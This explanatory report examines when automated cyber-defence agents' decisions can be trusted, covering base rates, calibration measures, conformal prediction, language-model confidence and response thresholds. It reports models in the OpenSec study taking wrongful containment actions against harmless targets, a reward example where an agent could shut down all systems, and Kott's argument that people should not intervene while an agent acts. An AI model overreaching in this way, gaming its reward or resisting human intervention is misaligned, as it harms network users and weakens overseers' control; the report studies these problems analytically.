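# When automated cyber-defence decisions can be trusted: confidence measures and metrics for acting on AI recommendations

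## What an automated cyber response does, and what confidence in it means

An automated cyber response is a defensive action that software chooses and carries out on a computer network, such as disconnecting a machine or blocking traffic to a suspicious address. The software that chooses the action is called a response agent. Defenders want these agents because attackers can move through a network faster than people can read alerts, and there are too few people to read them. But an action that stops an attacker also stops the machine's legitimate work. If the agent acts on a healthy machine, it causes a needless outage, and if it acts too late, it achieves nothing. Anyone who lets software act therefore needs to know how far to trust its decisions, preferably as a number, and what that number measures.

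Programs have long scanned traffic and files for signs of attack, while people decided what to do about the findings. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on agents that learn by trial and error. They found five times as many applications to detection as to response, and no autonomous system in operational use at that time. They illustrate the gap between detection and response with HermeticWiper, malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start up, which Russia released on the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Engineers analysed it and distributed the means to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

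### One incident, from sensor to recovery

In a large organisation, security monitoring is usually the job of a security operations centre, a team of in-house or outsourced analysts and their tools. The US standards institute NIST, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including a login or a software update. An incident is much rarer and is something that actually or imminently endangers information or a system, or breaks security rules. The centre spends most of its effort working out which events amount to incidents. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) puts a typical load at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, the vast majority of them false.

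*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) shows the steps in a ransomware case. Two small networks share a switch that also connects to the internet, and every server runs Windows XP. The sensor is an intrusion detection program, Snort, which compares passing traffic with patterns of known malware. One server's outbound connection matches the pattern for a program that encrypts files and demands payment. Snort issues an alert with a threat type, a priority and the two addresses involved. At this point, the centre's only evidence is that some traffic matched a pattern.

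The next step is judgement, which analysts call triage. NIST recommends a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of its severity and urgency. An analyst (or an agent) looks for supporting evidence in other logs, considers known false alarms and checks what the server is used for. In the ransomware case, the outbound traffic goes to a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to send instructions to infected machines.

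Someone then has to choose an action, and the fastest one isn't always the best. Responders sometimes let an attacker continue for a while to gather evidence, at the risk that the attacker reaches more systems. In the ransomware case, the plan starts with containment. The responders unplug the infected server's network cable and block all traffic to the attacker's address, then scan the switch for other machines contacting that address. They copy the infected disk bit for bit, wipe it, move every server to a supported operating system, restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect and keep monitoring. Gao and colleagues summarise these steps as six conditions that a full recovery must meet: containment, assessment of the damage, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening against a repeat, and restoration of service. The order of the steps matters because wiping the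 disk before copying it would destroy the evidence.

Carrying out an action also involves checking it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a design from a NATO research project for an agent that runs on the machine it defends. The agent's five functions are sensing, planning, negotiation with other agents, execution and learning. During execution, it monitors whether each step finished and had the intended effect, and changes the plan if either check fails. For recovery, NIST recommends that responders inspect backups for signs of compromise before using them, because restoring a compromised backup can let the attacker back in.

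Parts of this sequence already run without a person. The same guidance suggests letting security products automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, provided that staff can still choose containment actions manually. However, the authority to shut down or rebuild a critical service may belong to the organisation's leadership.

### What each action costs when it is wrong

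OpenC2 is a standard vocabulary for commands to security equipment. The list that Lohn and colleagues reproduce has about twenty verbs, from "scan" to "delete". Responses mostly use a handful of actions, each of which causes a characteristic kind of harm when the target is innocent.

| Action | What it does | Harm when the target was innocent | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Stops connections to or from an address or domain | Cuts people and programs off from a service they need | Remove the rule |
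| Isolate a host | Cuts a machine off from the network | Takes down every service the machine provides | Reconnect it |
| Revoke credentials | Disables an account or its current sessions | Locks a person out, or halts programs that run under the account | Re-enable the account and issue new passwords |
| Restore a machine | Wipes it and rebuilds it from a backup | Destroys recent data, and evidence too | Often impossible without an earlier copy |
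| Patch a machine | Installs corrected software | Interrupts service, and may break programs that rely on the old version | Reinstall the old version |

Rollback means reversing a response and restoring the earlier state. It works well for a firewall rule but badly for a wiped disk. Even where it restores the configuration, it can't undo the hours of lost service. Kott concedes that no design can rule out an agent "breaking" a friendly computer, and argues that defenders must weigh this risk against the losses from doing nothing. That seems the right comparison, but defenders can't make it without some idea of how often the agent is wrong.

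A true positive is an alarm about a machine that really is compromised, a false positive is an alarm about a healthy one, and a false negative is a compromise that raised no alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The detection rate, often called recall, is the share of real compromises that raise an alarm. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 for their system on recorded attacks by a red team, people who attack a network with its owner's permission. Roughly nine alarms in ten were right, and about one attack event in eight went unnoticed. Both figures are necessary because an agent that raised an alarm about every machine would detect every compromise but would not help anyone tell compromised machines from healthy ones.

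A false positive by itself takes up some of an analyst's time. It becomes a wrongful response only when the agent acts on it. A wrongful response is an automated response against a machine, account or connection that was not compromised.

### Two kinds of response agent

Some response agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The agent acts in a cyber gym, a simulated network with a simulated attacker, and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. A training program repeatedly adjusts the agent to favour behaviour that scored well. Such an agent can learn long sequences of moves, but people have to build the simulator by hand and write the reward. Gao and colleagues object that the approach compresses the meaning of logs and alerts into short strings of numbers. Lohn and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of writing the reward with an agent told to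 keep malware off all systems, which could succeed by turning them all off.

Other agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They read logs and alerts as text and already have general security knowledge, so they do not need a purpose-built simulator. However, they can propose actions that sound plausible but do not fit the case, and they can lose track of earlier findings during a long incident.

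Several recent designs combine reinforcement learning with language models. In SENTINEL-RL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning decides which evidence to gather and when to give a verdict, while language models explain the proposal to the analyst and check that the evidence supports it. Gao and colleagues apply a planning method from reinforcement learning to a fairly small language model. The model proposes several actions, simulates the recovery that would follow from each and picks the best. If later alerts differ from its predictions, it revises its hypothesis about the attack.

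The meaning of a confidence figure depends on the system's design. An agent trained by reinforcement learning typically assigns a probability to each available action, but that number reflects how strongly training favoured the action, not how likely the machine is to be compromised. A language model can write that it is 95% sure, but it produces that statement in the same way as any other text.

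### Who makes the decision

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent act and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in individual decisions, although people built the agent and set its limits.

SENTINEL-RL keeps a human in the loop, so the system cannot change anything on the network until an operator clicks to approve. Its median time from detection to approval is 6.3 seconds, which leaves the operator hardly any time to check the recommendation. Approval this quick may not be a real check, but a careful review would lose the speed that justified using the agent. Project Griffin, a US Army pilot, leans towards oversight on the loop. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026), the Army wants agents that adjust firewalls and patch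 vulnerabilities by themselves, with a master kill switch and an undo function.

Kott argues that people should not intervene at all while a cyber-defence agent is acting, and compares them to passengers in a self-driving car. A passenger who rarely drives any more is less likely than the car to avoid a sudden pedestrian, and should leave the controls alone. Kott considers people even less suited to intervening in cyber defence, because there is too much data and events move too fast for the human mind. People should instead shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training and tests, and adjust those goals afterwards at leisure. This is persuasive for the situation Kott has in mind, where malware has already cut a vehicle or robot off from its operators. It is less persuasive for a headquarters with analysts on shift, where there is time to ask a person about some decisions. Lohn and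 colleagues point out that large file transfers take time even for a machine, and that an automated attacker may go slowly on purpose to avoid notice.

Armed forces have so far been cautious. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that an official of US Cyber Command rules out releasing any "human-out-of-the-loop tool". Army Cyber Command already uses agents, and its head describes people there as "in and on the loop", according to a report by AFCEA, a military communications association. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that officials are also asking whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. It should probably vary with the action as well, because quarantining one file and shutting down a server call for different levels of permission.

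### Three things to be confident about

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to a judgement to indicate how likely the judgement is to be right. In automated response, the score could apply to at least three judgements. The first is that a particular machine is compromised. The second is that a particular action, taken now, will leave the network better off than the alternatives would. The third is that the system, over many decisions, acts when it should and holds back when it should. Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026) are concerned with something like the third judgement when they write in *Open Security Benchmark* that the question about security agents is no longer whether they can produce an answer but whether anyone should trust it.

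A system can identify a threat correctly and still act against the wrong targets. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four language models in charge of 40 simulated incidents each. As an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data, the model read logs and emails, some of them planted to mislead it, and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Depending on the model, between 45% and 82.5% of incidents included at least one wrong containment action. (Barnes calls this the false positive rate, which more often means the share of healthy machines that raise an alarm.) The worst model, GPT-5.2, took containment action in every incident, on average around the fourth of fifteen steps. Barnes concludes that the models lacked restraint, not the ability to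 detect. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the results show that agents can do very well on detection alone and still take many wrong actions.

Gao and colleagues' agent reached full recovery up to 23% faster than leading general-purpose models, which is evidence that its actions help. But their results have a different gap. Every case began from a confirmed attack, so they don't show whether the agent can tell a compromised machine from a healthy one.

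Suppose a military network has 10,000 machines, one of which is a supply server. Units send it requests for fuel and spare parts, and depots check it to see what to ship. One night a sensor raises an alert because the server has started connecting, under an administrator's account, to an outside address it has never contacted. A response agent classifies the server as compromised, attaches a high confidence score and recommends isolating it.

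Even if the agent is right about the compromise, isolating the machine may do little good. Vallabhaneni and colleagues warn that isolation can cut off an attacker's access or merely push the attacker to another machine, and an attacker with the administrator's password can reach many others. Isolation would then stop supply requests without stopping the intrusion, and revoking the credentials first might have been better. One correct diagnosis also wouldn't make the agent reliable, since it may have isolated a dozen healthy machines in the same month.

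The reverse inference also fails, because an agent with an excellent record on thousands of office laptops may have met very few supply servers, and an unannounced overnight software migration could produce exactly this alert. If the operator disconnects the server and the alert was false, units wait for fuel because of their own defenders. If the operator holds off and the alert was genuine, an attacker can read, and perhaps alter, the record of which supplies go where. The operator has only one number to go on, and it probably measures only the chance that the server is compromised.

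## How an alert becomes a probability that can be relied on

The number attached to the supply server's alert should be the probability that the server is compromised. Most detectors instead produce a score that rises as activity looks more suspicious, and engineers evaluate the score by testing it on known attacks and known harmless activity. To convert a score into a probability, an operator needs those test results and the base rate, which is the share of machines in the network that are compromised. No single alert contains the base rate, which is tiny in a well-run network.

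### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that 10 of a network's 10,000 machines are compromised, and that a detector flags 90% of compromised machines and 1% of healthy ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 compromised machines and about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts are correct, so the precision is about 8%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

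P(compromised | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The numerator is the chance that a randomly chosen machine is compromised and raises an alarm. The denominator adds the chance that the machine is healthy but still raises an alarm. Because healthy machines outnumber compromised ones by 999 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real detections.

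| Share of healthy machines that raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1 | about 90% |

Catching more of the compromised machines barely raises precision. Even a detector that caught all ten would have a precision of only 9% if its false-alarm rate were 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a small site with a few dozen users. The site's computers write a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than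 measuring them, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Axelsson also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's network with 26 types of attack. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%.

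A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, and Axelsson lists the choice of unit among the open problems. The detector in the table checks each machine once. If it checked every hour at the 0.01% rate, it would raise about 24 false alarms a day rather than one in total. Even if the repeated checks found all ten compromised machines, fewer than a third of the flagged machines would be compromised.

An alarm with a precision of 8% is still useful because it raises the probability of compromise about eightyfold, and a second piece of evidence can raise it much further. Before any alarm, the odds of compromise are 1 to 999. The alarm is 90 times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one (90% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, to roughly 1 to 11. If a second detector with the same error rates also fires, the odds become about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. This calculation holds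 only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. An unannounced software migration that sets off one of them may well set off the other, and then the second alarm adds almost no evidence of compromise.

Canale tested a practical version of this idea, in which each weak signal raises a running risk score for a person or machine, and part of the risk spreads to whatever is linked to it. In a simulation that allowed ten false alarms a day, spreading the risk raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several parts of the network. The simulation logs everything, which favours the method. On one real set of login records, Canale's systems found the red team's activity only once within the same limit. The risk score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't a probability. The system raises an alert at 0.7, which doesn't mean that 70% of such alerts are real.

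Base rates also limit how far an operator can rely on published test results. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested language models on 50 real and 50 false alerts, then on 5 real and 30 false ones. A model that confirms 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones would have a precision of 90% when half the alerts are real, but only 8% when one in a hundred is. The precision of 0.91 that Vallabhaneni and colleagues report likewise depends on the mix of attacks and normal activity in their recordings.

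### Measuring whether the figure is right

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. Of the judgements given 90% confidence, about 90% should prove right, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Checking this requires a set of past judgements that someone has since confirmed to be right or wrong.

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of verdicts that proved right on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. If a system gives 100 verdicts a confidence of 60% and 60 of them are right, the result is on the diagonal. If it gives another 100 a confidence of 90% and 70 are right, it is overconfident at that level, and the result is 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

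Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Here the ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10. With real data, evaluators usually sort the scores into ten bands, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each band's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts.

The Brier score takes the difference between each verdict's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages the squares. A right verdict at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The 200 verdicts average 0.245. The average would have been 0.225 if the first hundred had been given 70% confidence, which matches how often they were right. Lower is better for both measures.

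Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well a detector separates compromised machines from healthy ones. If one machine in a thousand on a network is compromised, a detector that gives every machine a 0.1% chance of compromise has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for finding the compromised machines.

Both can make a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare. Suppose that the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate attaches a confidence of 90% to each of its 109 alarms, and correctly gives nearly zero to everything else. Only 8% of its alarms are right, far below the stated 90%, but alarms make up only about 1% of all judgements, so the ECE over the whole network is roughly 0.009. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, cite 0.01 or less as typical of a well-calibrated model, so this detector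 would appear well calibrated. An evaluator should compute calibration over the alarms alone, or over the judgements confident enough to trigger an action.

### Why good detectors give bad figures, and how to correct them

Accuracy depends largely on ranking suspicious machines above clean ones, while calibration depends on the actual values of the scores. If an engineer replaced every score with its square root, the ranking would stay the same and an adjusted cut-off would catch the same machines, but a score of 25% would become 50%.

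Training alone can produce such distortions. Engineers often train detectors on data in which half the examples are attacks, since a realistic mixture would contain hardly any. In that data, a 90% score means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an attack. In a network where one machine in a thousand is compromised, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.9%. Training also distorts the scores of neural networks by pushing their probabilities towards certainty, even on examples they already classify correctly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that a threshold set on such raw scores may not match the actual risk.

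Recalibration corrects the detector's scores without retraining it. An engineer runs the detector on labelled cases not used in training, fits a curve that converts each raw score into the frequency observed at that score, and applies the curve to new alerts. For the 200 verdicts above, the curve would turn 90% into 70% and leave 60% unchanged. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which softens extreme probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never falls as the score rises, which suits irregular distortions but needs more data. None of the three makes the detector better at telling a compromised machine from a healthy one.

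The corrected scores then need to be tested on cases that were not used to fit the curve. Siddiq and colleagues fitted their curves on 50 programming tasks and tested them on 50 others. For alerts, the equivalent is to keep all the alerts from one intrusion together, in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the system recognises an attack that was also in the fitting set.

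Labelling is the most time-consuming step. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, put an analyst's review at about an hour per detection, so reviewing a hundred detections takes about a hundred hours. Even with that many, if the true precision is 90%, the measured precision will usually fall between 84% and 96%. Distinguishing a precision of 99% from 97% requires several hundred reviewed detections.

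### Conformal prediction

Recalibrating a score does not guarantee a limit on how far off it may still be. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, but it applies to a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) uses it to decide which alerts a language model may label without an analyst. For each alert, the model divides its probability among four attack techniques: flooding a service, guessing passwords, exploiting a software flaw and scanning for open ports. A mislabelled alert could trigger the wrong containment measure.

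1. Li takes 200 past alerts whose technique is known. For each, the misfit score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true technique, so a probability of 80% becomes a misfit of 0.2.
2. Li sorts the 200 misfit scores. For an error target of 5%, the 191st smallest becomes the cut-off (95% of 201, rounded up).
3. For a new alert, the system computes the misfit of each of the four techniques and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
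4. If exactly one technique remains, the system applies that label. If several remain, or none, the alert goes to an analyst.

With a cut-off of 0.6, for example, the system keeps any technique to which the model assigns a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives two techniques 80% and 15%, the system keeps only the first and labels the alert automatically. If it gives them 50% and 45%, the system keeps both and sends the alert to a person.

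The true technique is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 95% of the time if the new alert is the same sort of case as the 200 old ones. When the misfit score for its true technique is ranked with the 200 old scores, it is equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 191 is 191/201, just over 95%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model leaves longer lists and sends more alerts to analysts.

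The method requires past and future cases to be alike. Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling all the cases, old and new, would not change the probability of the whole sequence. Attackers who change their tactics break this condition, and *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes drastic changes that the method's own tests for exchangeability cannot detect.

Li tested six language models on three datasets with four error targets, for a total of 72 combinations. In 65 of them, the wrong labels stayed within the target in all five random splits of the data. This check is stricter than the guarantee, which applies only to the average. With the 5% target, the system on average labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly and 1.5% wrongly, and left the rest to analysts.

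However, the 5% target counts wrong labels as a share of all alerts, including those the system did not label, so a system that never acts would meet any such target. In Li's results, one model labelled 6.3% of alerts correctly and 3.6% wrongly on data from internet-connected devices. It met the 5% target, yet more than a third of its automatic labels were wrong. Li therefore also requires a minimum rate of action. If the system must act on at least half of all alerts and may mislabel at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 10% of its actions can be wrong. Sixteen of the 18 pairs of model and dataset passed this combined test.

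Li's test alerts were also all real attacks, so the experiment measures whether the system can name an attack and leaves out false alarms. Including false alarms would raise the base-rate problem again. In the 10,000-machine network, a system that always answered "healthy" would be right about 99.9% of machines and would easily meet a 95% guarantee. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports this problem in passport-style photographs. For one of the rules such photographs must meet, overall coverage was on target, but the method included the right answer for only about 40% of the photographs that broke the rule. Computing a separate cut-off for each class raised that figure to about 90%.

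The same repair should work for compromised machines, but a 95% guarantee for that class needs at least 19 known compromises. With only ten, the formula requires the eleventh smallest of ten scores, which does not exist, so the procedure has to keep "compromised" as a possibility for every machine.

### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

With a language model, the engineer must first choose which number to calibrate. The engineer can prompt the model for a confidence figure, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the software exposes token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word or part of a word, the engineer can use those instead.

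Few studies have measured any of these on security tasks. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) described calibration in security as unexplored and knew of only one earlier article, on writing code. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since companies keep the details of their real networks private, as Engelberg and colleagues point out.

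*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best general evidence on the confidence that models state. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. More importantly, their stated confidence changed far too little with the difficulty of the task. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. For a guess within one year, they stated 34%, while the true probability, based on US life tables, was about 10%. For a guess within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92%. Models trained to reason in writing before answering were much better calibrated on this test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others.

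In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, models were right over 90% of the time when they expressed high confidence. Capable models find many exam questions easy, which may explain this reassuring result. Unfamiliar intrusions are hard to assess, so a model's stated confidence about them is likely to be too high.

Siddiq and colleagues found severe overconfidence on a hard security task. They had three models write 36,000 short programs in response to requests that invite security flaws, then tested whether each program worked and resisted attack. Only 5% to 17% did both. The models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.25 and 0.48, nearly all of it overconfidence. When the models had to repair flaws inside large existing projects, the ECE rose to about 0.7. These were small or older models, so the error levels are probably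 out of date. Michael and colleagues also found that calibration worsened on harder work.

Token probabilities did worse in the same study, with an ECE of about 0.80. They measure how predictable the next piece of text is, and insecure code can be very predictable to a model. For a one-word verdict such as "malicious", the token probability is a more sensible measure of confidence, unless the model has reasoned in writing first. The written reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the final word is almost certain whether or not the conclusion is right. Khanna et al. and Michael et al. both encountered this problem.

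Mezzi and colleagues used token probabilities to measure GPT-4o's confidence in the facts it extracted from 350 reports about hacking groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the kind of fact. Further training on similar reports made most of these figures worse. When the retrained model had to name the vulnerabilities a group had exploited without a report to read, it was nearly always wrong despite being nearly always sure, and the ECE reached 0.91.

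Measuring agreement between repeated answers takes more computing time but requires no access to the model's internals. If eight of ten separate investigations conclude that a server is compromised, agreement is 80%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a system that takes a majority vote of this kind. Siddiq and colleagues report an ECE near zero for agreement, but the result is circular because their agreement figure is the share of 20 programs that passed the security tests, so it was computed from the correct answers. An operator facing a live alert doesn't have the correct answers and can only count how many investigations agree. Those investigations can agree on an error, because the same model reading the same misleading log will tend to make the same mistake.

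Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike used two models. The first reads a detection from a Windows computer, reasons about it and gives a verdict. The second reads the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. They trained the second model on the first model's attempts at about 388,000 detections that analysts had already labelled. This training was necessary because an untrained model in the same role gave nearly everything a confidence of about 73%, so no threshold could pick out the verdicts that were safe to act on.

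CrowdStrike's analysts were willing to let software close detections if 98% of those it closed were harmless. The engineers set a confidence threshold that met this target on two weeks of data. In the following week, only 90.8% of the closed detections were harmless, so about one closure in eleven was wrong, compared with the one in fifty the analysts would accept. At the same threshold, the system closed 64.8% of the harmless detections, three times as many as a model that gave a verdict without reasoning. The threshold for malicious verdicts came much closer to its target, reaching 98.9% against 99%. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the decision an operator faces, and it suggests that a trained confidence score can be useful but needs checking against new cases.

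Even a correct confidence figure can mislead when the verdict is "harmless". Canale let a language model close any alert it classified as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. This removed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached the model. Suppose that 10 alerts in 1,000 are real attacks, and that the model closes 891 of the false alarms and 4 of the real attacks. Then 99.6% of its closures are correct. If the model gave each closure a confidence of 99.6%, it would be perfectly calibrated on those closures, even though it had closed four of the ten real attacks.

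## How sure to be before acting

Whether to isolate the supply server depends on the harm each possible mistake would do as well as the probability that the server is compromised, even if that probability is well calibrated. A 10% chance of compromise is reason enough to disconnect a spare laptop, but perhaps not a server that a whole operation relies on.

### The response threshold

Let p be the probability that the server is compromised and D the disruption from a wrongful response. Let L be the loss that a correct response avoids, after subtracting the outage it causes. D and L can be in money, hours of lost service or points on an invented scale, as long as both use the same unit. On average, isolating the server gains pL from the cases in which it is compromised and loses (1 − p)D from the cases in which it is healthy. Isolation therefore beats doing nothing when

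pL > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D / (D + L).

The right-hand side is the response threshold. If a wrongful isolation does 20 points of harm (D) and a correct one prevents 180, the threshold is 20/200, or 10%. If staff can reconnect the server within minutes, D might fall to 2 and the threshold to about 1%. If the server is vital to a current operation, D might rise to 720 and the threshold to 80%. A single alarm that puts p at about 8% would justify isolation only when staff can reconnect the server quickly, while two independent alarms that raise p to 89% would justify it in all three cases.

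The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of D to L. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine wrongful isolations for each correct one. If nobody is available to check the alert, requiring 90% confidence before acting makes sense only when a wrongful response does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) presents the general rule, which it credits to earlier work by Elkan. The rule gives each of the four combinations of decision and truth its own value. The threshold is 50% when both kinds of error are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that people who rank systems by accuracy implicitly assume this. In criminal sentencing, they would be treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

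*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* applies the formula to the choice between passing an alert to an analyst and closing it. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. On a standard set of recorded traffic, one classifier with a 50% threshold missed 27,400 attacks and passed on 12,034 false alarms. With recalibrated scores and the 9.1% threshold, it missed 77 attacks and passed on 18,007 false alarms. The reported 93% drop in weighted errors comes partly from using the same ten-to-one ratio to set the threshold and score the result. Still, detecting about 27,000 more attacks is worth about 6,000 more false alarms under almost any plausible weighting. A real network with few attacks would gain fewer detections for each extra false alarm.

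Calibration is especially useful when the consequences of errors change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an operator with a calibrated score can move the threshold, whereas a system tuned for one threshold may be very unreliable at others. For example, a detector whose probabilities are accurate only around 10% is little help if the threshold rises to 80%.

Engineers can also lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, describe a web application that runs as four identical copies. When one copy shows signs of attack, the software restarts it from a clean image, which takes about ten seconds, while the other three handle the traffic. A needless restart does almost no harm, so the software can act on weak evidence.

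### When to ask a person first

Usually the operator has a third choice, which is to have an analyst check the alert before anyone acts. The review costs c in analyst time. The delay forfeits a share d of L, because the attacker keeps working in the meantime. If the analyst always reaches the right answer, the expected costs compared with a perfect, instant decision are:

- acting at once: (1 − p)D
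- ignoring the alert: pL
- asking: c + dpL

Asking for a review has a lower expected loss than ignoring the alert when p exceeds c / ((1 − d)L). Acting at once has a lower expected loss than asking when p exceeds (D − c) / (D + dL). Suppose that a review of the supply server loses 1 point (c = 1), plus a tenth of L if the attack is real (d = 0.1). A single alarm puts p at 8%. The expected loss is then about 15 points for ignoring the alert, 18 for isolating the server and 2.5 for asking.

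| Situation | D | d | Threshold if nobody can review | Ignore below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Quick rollback | 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Server vital to an operation | 720 | 10% | 80% | 0.6% | 97% |
| Ordinary night, fast attacker | 20 | 90% | 10% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

The operator should ask a reviewer when the probability falls between the values in the last two columns. In the ordinary case, having a reviewer available raises the probability required for immediate isolation from 10% to 50%. Against a fast attacker, the range in which asking makes sense nearly disappears. With the values used here, it vanishes once the delay loses more than about 94% of L.

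The survey *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) estimates c at about $80 per alert. This assumes ten minutes of a junior analyst's time for each alert, plus two hours of a senior colleague's time for half of them. If one point is worth $80, the figures in the example become $1,600 for a wrongful isolation and $14,400 for a correct one. Wages alone probably understate c on a busy night, because each review delays other alerts.

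Analysts also make mistakes. If they miss a tenth of real compromises and approve a tenth of wrongful isolations, the expected loss from asking at 8% rises from 2.5 to about 5.7 points. That is still far below the expected loss from either alternative, so the case for asking doesn't depend on perfect reviewers. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes error-free reviewers in a similar model of medical diagnosis, where software decides the clear cases and a doctor decides the rest.

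Canale simulated this choice with 73 attacks over a day and a half. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, a language model isolated a target if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless, and sent the rest to a person. This version needed 6 reviews a day and contained attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17. At the supply server's prices, reviewing every alert is better unless containing an attack 20 minutes later forfeits nearly half of L.

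Most of the damage came from alerts that the model closed. Wrongful isolations, which made up 2 of its 16 actions a day, caused relatively little. In the table, ignoring an alert is right only when the chance of compromise is below 0.6%, or 5.6% against a fast attacker, so a model that closes alerts it judges harmless needs to be that sure. When Canale also required 95% confidence before isolation, the wrongful share fell only from about 12% to 9%, whereas a calibrated score would have kept it below 5%. These shares are based on a few dozen actions, but they suggest that raising a threshold on an uncalibrated score may achieve little.

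### Why each action needs its own threshold

The operator could also respond to the alert by blocking the one outside address instead of isolating the server. Blocking might do 1 point of harm if the server is healthy and prevent 60 points if it is compromised, so it is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 1.6%. At 8%, the operator should block the address and leave the server connected.

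Having a milder action available also raises the confidence needed for a drastic one. Compared with blocking, isolation loses 19 more points when it is wrong and saves 120 more when it is right. Isolation is therefore better than blocking only when confidence is above 19/139, or about 14%, even though it beats doing nothing from 10%. A single cut-off for all "high-confidence" responses would be too strict for blocking, too lax for wiping the disk, or both.

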